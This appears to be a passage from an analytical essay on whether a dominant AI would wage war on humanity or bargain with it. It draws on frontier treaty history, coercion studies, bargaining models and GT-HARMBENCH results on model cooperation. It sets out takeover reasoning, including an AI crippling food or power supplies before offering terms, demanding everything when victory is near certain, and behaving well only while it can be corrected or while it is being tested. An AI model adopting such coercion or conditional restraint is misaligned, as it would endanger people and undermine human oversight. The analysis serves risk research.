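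In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) doubt that current training methods create values of this kind. Borrowing a distinction from Kant, they argue that today's models act in accordance with duty but not for the sake of duty, because training teaches them to produce the expected outputs without understanding the norms behind them. They propose that humans gradually loosen their control, as parents do, so that AIs can develop their own norms. They argue mainly by analogy with child-rearing and Freud's theory of the mind. Such analogies can suggest a method but can't show that it would work on an AI.

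Even an AI with norms of its own might not feel bound by an early bargain. People often think that a promise made under threat doesn't count, and an AI might take the same view of terms it accepted while humans could delete it. This is a practical reason to offer AIs fair terms while humans are still in control. An AI might also keep its promise too literally. If it had promised only that it wouldn't take human property, it could make the air unbreathable without breaking its word.

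The AI that becomes dominant may also not be the one that made the promise. Developers regularly replace their systems, so humans might make a bargain with one AI and later face its successor. A company still owes its debts when its managers change, and contracts with AIs could similarly bind their successors. But once no court could enforce this rule, it would protect people only if the successor thought it should honour an earlier AI's promises.

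## Evidence from human history and from present AI systems

No AI has ever been strong enough to choose between attacking humanity and sparing it, so nobody can test models of that choice directly. Indirect evidence comes from the many cases in which people have held great power over other people, and from present AI systems, which researchers can already watch choose between attack and restraint on a small scale.

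### Treaties and battles on the American frontier

During the conquest of North America, the settlers' military advantage grew while they continued to want land. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) compares how often Native Americans and white settlers made treaties with how often they fought. Reason's summary, *The War-Treaty Ratio*, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and after the army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.

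In Fearon's model, a growing advantage should have lowered the price of land without causing more wars, because fighting would still have left both sides worse off than a deal. So although this evidence seems to support the view that a side attacks once it can win easily, Anderson and McChesney had to explain why the two sides stopped making deals.

Part of their answer is that the people who wanted war no longer had to fight it or pay for it themselves. Until the 1840s, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. After the United States established a standing army during the Mexican War, they could leave the danger and expense to others. The army also created a class of professional soldiers, who could win promotion in battle even if the country as a whole was worse off for fighting.

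A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose settlers have a 0.9 chance of winning a piece of land worth 1, and fighting causes them losses worth 0.2. If the people who decide on war bear all the losses, they will accept any deal that gives them more than 0.7 of the land. If they bear only a tenth of the losses, they will hold out for more than 0.88, but a deal is still possible. If they gain a net 0.15 from fighting, they will want more than 1.05, which exceeds the value of all the land, so no deal can satisfy them.

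A unified AI that bore its own losses would not have this reason to fight, but a group of AIs might, if those that started a war could leave most of the damage to the others.

The evidence can't isolate the army's effect, because the frontier moved west as the army grew. Anderson and McChesney themselves thought less clearly defined property rights among some western peoples probably made deals harder to reach. Railways and a growing settler population also raised the demand for land.

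The government didn't always keep the deals it made, either. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay that blames federal policy for most of the violence, describes how the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre, and the government failed to pay as agreed. By 1862, thousands of settlers were moving in and the crops had failed, so the Sioux tried to take the land back by force. They lost within about a month. In 1871 Congress voted to ratify no more treaties with Native nations.

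This history gives reason to doubt Hanson's hope that law would protect humans after they had nothing left to trade. The early United States recognised Native nations as sovereign. Over the following century, its courts, Congress and presidents changed the rules to give settlers easier access to the land, and the nations harmed by these changes had no power to stop them.

### What a treaty can hide

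A weaker side may sign a treaty that it wasn't free to refuse. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) examined the terms of treaties between the United States and Native Americans and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid for land. This matches Fearon's model, which predicts that a side losing power gets peace on worse terms.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, argue that much of the violence came before the bargaining over land. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use against a Native group, and the group chooses how strongly to resist. Violence here includes threats, as well as settling in ways that spread disease and drove away the animals the group hunted. The settlers then offer to pay for the land, and if the group rejects the offer,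 the two sides go to war. Settlers in the model use violence because it lowers the price they have to pay.

The following numbers illustrate the reasoning but are not from the paper. Suppose the land is worth 10 to the people who live on it, and they have a 40% chance of keeping it in a war that would cost them 1. War is worth 3 to them, so they will sell for 3 or more. If hunger and disease cut their chance of winning to 20%, they will sell for 1. The settlers therefore gain from any violence that lowers the chance this much and costs them less than 2.

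The near-extinction of the buffalo by 1882 may have worked in a similar way. Hunters killed them for hides worth up to $3.50 each, but General Philip Sheridan also defended the slaughter as the only way to bring lasting peace. A dominant AI could likewise damage humanity's food or power supplies before offering people a deal. Anyone who counted only wars would then miss the earlier damage and record the outcome as a peaceful settlement.

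In the model, war can also occur because the weaker side does not value what the stronger side can pay, a cause that Fearon's simple version leaves out. Suppose the land is also worth 10 to the settlers, who have a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost them 1. War is worth 5 to them, so they will pay up to 5 for the land. If the Native group values the payment in full, the two sides can agree on a price between 3 and 5. If each unit of payment is worth only half as much to the group as to the settlers, the group needs a payment of at least 6, and the settlers would rather fight.

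Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that war is less likely when the weaker group depends more on the settlers' economy, and more likely when that group is more attached to its land. They suggest this may help explain why fighting increased in the west, where settlers may have been less able to make Native peoples dependent on them. The standing army is a competing explanation, and a count of treaties and battles isn't enough to tell which is right.

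Humans would probably value much of what a powerful AI could offer, such as medicine. But they might value it far less if they had to give up control over their own future in exchange, in which case no offer would be enough.

In an extension of the model, outside supporters make it easier for the group to resist, so the settlers use less violence and pay more for the land. The paper's modern example is the veterans who joined the protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline at Standing Rock. People facing a dominant AI would need supporters who could still make a difference, which probably means other AIs.

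### Weak states that refuse

An AI that preferred a deal to a war would presumably begin by demanding something. Weaker states have often refused demands from powerful ones. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state demanded that another change something, such as who held a piece of territory, and threatened to use force if it refused. The threatened states complied fully in 41% of cases.

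| State making the threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

These threats may have failed for reasons other than power. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these can't replace an analysis that accounts for other factors. A weak state probably makes a threat only when it has an unusually good chance of success, while a strong one can risk a threat that is less likely to work. Some states want their threats to be refused. Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum in July 1914, because that would give them a public justification for war.

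We also can't tell from the figures whether a large gap in power makes war more or less likely, because a state whose threat fails may back down instead of fighting. Sechser left out cases where a state seized what it wanted before making any demand, which is how a dominant AI might well behave. Weak states that gave in before anyone threatened them don't appear in the data either. The data do show that weaker states often refuse demands, even when the other side could probably force them to comply.

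One explanation, from Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010), is that a state that gives in may look like an easy target, so it expects more demands later. The stronger state could make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that powerful states tend to underestimate how much their targets worry about later demands, so they offer too little. This is the extortion problem that Byrnes raised about AIs, viewed from the victim's side.

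His main example is the crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded that November. Under the peace treaty of March 1940, Finland gave up more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded, but kept its independence.

*Coercion, Survival, and War*, a book on thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, puts more weight on survival, arguing that weak states resist when they think giving in would threaten their existence. The book suggests that the United States sometimes made such demands anyway because they reduced the political and diplomatic damage of going to war. An AI that demanded the power to switch off every human weapon would also be making a demand that people could see as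 a threat to their existence.

A dominant AI might understand people well enough to avoid the Soviet Union's mistake, but it would still have little reason to be generous. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 to the AI, it has a 0.99 chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.01. If humans are equally likely to accept or reject a demand for everything, making that demand gives the AI 0.99 on average. An offer that left humans 0.05 and was certain to be accepted would give it only 0.95, so it does better to demand everything and risk a war. If war would instead reduce its payoff by 0.2, demanding everything would give it about 0.9, and it would make the milder offer.

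Human pride could make an attack more likely. Sechser cites other scholars who suggest that threats humiliate their targets and that people resist losses especially strongly. People may react in these ways even when they are unlikely to win. Bargaining models usually assume that the weaker side accepts any offer that is better than war, but people might refuse such an offer and provoke an attack that the AI would have preferred to avoid.

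An AI might have more success with threats meant to deter people from acting than with threats meant to make them act. Sechser notes that several studies found deterrent threats more likely to work when the state making them was stronger. An AI might therefore need less force to stop people from building a rival AI than to make them hand over their off-switches.

### Useful partners and useless ones

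Strong groups sometimes trade with weak ones even when they could rob them. The caravans Leeson describes in west central Africa, for example, bought rubber and ivory from villagers on credit. The villagers protected themselves by keeping little worth stealing. Refusing to deal with a caravan that had robbed them would not have protected them, because they couldn't move away and the caravan could return.

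Frontier settlers wanted existing land, while the caravans wanted goods that the villagers had yet to collect. The difference fits Thompson's argument that an AI's treatment of people would depend partly on whether it wanted their future output. But two cases can't establish a general rule, and he chose the African one because it illustrates his theory. In the introduction to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, he also mentions Viking raids on coastal Europe and feudal lords who extracted tribute from their serfs. Leeson's evidence, much of it from travellers' reports, shows that trade on credit happened, but not what share of villages escaped violence.

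*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives two examples from outside human politics of what happens once the weaker partner has nothing to contribute. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion once it had a substitute.

In both cases the loss followed the replacement, as expected from Mohseni's argument about independence, and neither case involved anything like a war. Owners could breed fewer horses and sell the ones they no longer needed. Evolution doesn't make decisions, so a cell can lose a part that is no longer useful without anything attacking it. Humans control their own reproduction and would notice if an AI tried to reduce their numbers, so a similar decline in humans might involve much more conflict.

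The two examples are also selective. Most complex cells still have mitochondria because they need them. People still keep some horses for sport and company, a motive closer to the slight preference for sparing humans that Christiano describes than to economic need. But there are far fewer horses than there used to be, even with that preference.

People who expect an AI to take what it wants often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that this is because people can't communicate with ants. An AI could easily explain its terms to humans. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing to offer, but they could clean places that people can't reach or chase away other insects in return for a little food. People can't take these services by force, since they need the ants alive to do the work.

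This weakens the comparison with ants, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to trade. People could communicate with horses well enough to plough a field, but still replaced them with tractors. Even a builder who could talk to ants would make a deal with them to leave a building site only if that took less effort than bulldozing the nest. When communication makes a deal possible, whether the stronger side wants one still depends on its other options.

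### How present AI models choose

Experiments with AI models don't rely on comparing an AI with a settler or an ant. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios involving matters such as military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice. In each scenario, two players each choose between two actions. In the main results, each model played against itself. In 39% of cases on average, the models failed to choose the action that was best for the two players together.

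Most of the scenarios are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein use the prisoner's dilemma to model relations between humans and AIs without legal rights. In chicken, mutual attack is the worst result for both players, so a player that expects an attack should give way. In a stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other does, so distrust is the only reason not to cooperate. The table gives the share of choices that were best for both players together.

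| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Models with the same incentives behaved very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. In a scenario where a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development, Claude chose the limits and Grok chose to speed up development. This difference presumably comes from how developers trained the models, and arguments that predict an attack from incentives alone don't account for it.

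Some of the choices don't fit a simple account of self-interest. Gemini 3 Flash mostly cooperated in the stag hunt, where mutual trust benefits both players, and mostly didn't in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by betraying its partner. But Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 cooperated in less than a third of stag hunts, even though it would have lost nothing by cooperating with a partner that did the same.

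DeepSeek V3.2 made the jointly best choice 87% of the time in chicken, where mutual attack would have been a disaster, but only 8% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where it was merely worse than peace. If a much stronger AI behaved the same way, it might hold back only as long as humans could make a war disastrous for it. The gap may overstate the effect, because the score for chicken often gives full credit to outcomes where only one player gives way.

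GT-HARMBENCH can't show how a model would treat a weaker opponent. Cobben and colleagues used games in which both players have the same options and payoffs, so that differences in power wouldn't affect the results. The model also has to choose as someone like the defence minister, so its answer may reflect a judgement about what a minister ought to do rather than what the model would do to achieve a goal of its own.

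Models might also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. When Cobben and colleagues checked the written reasoning of ten models, they found signs of this in only 0.34% of samples, though a model could suspect a test without writing it down. They also found that changing the game could improve the results by up to 31%, with mediation working best. A mediator is harder to imagine between humans and a dominant AI, because the AI would have to accept the mediator's decisions.

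None of these models was dominant, and their choices in the scenarios gave them no power over anyone. Restraint under these conditions is weak evidence of how a dominant AI would act, because a model may behave well only while humans can correct or replace it.
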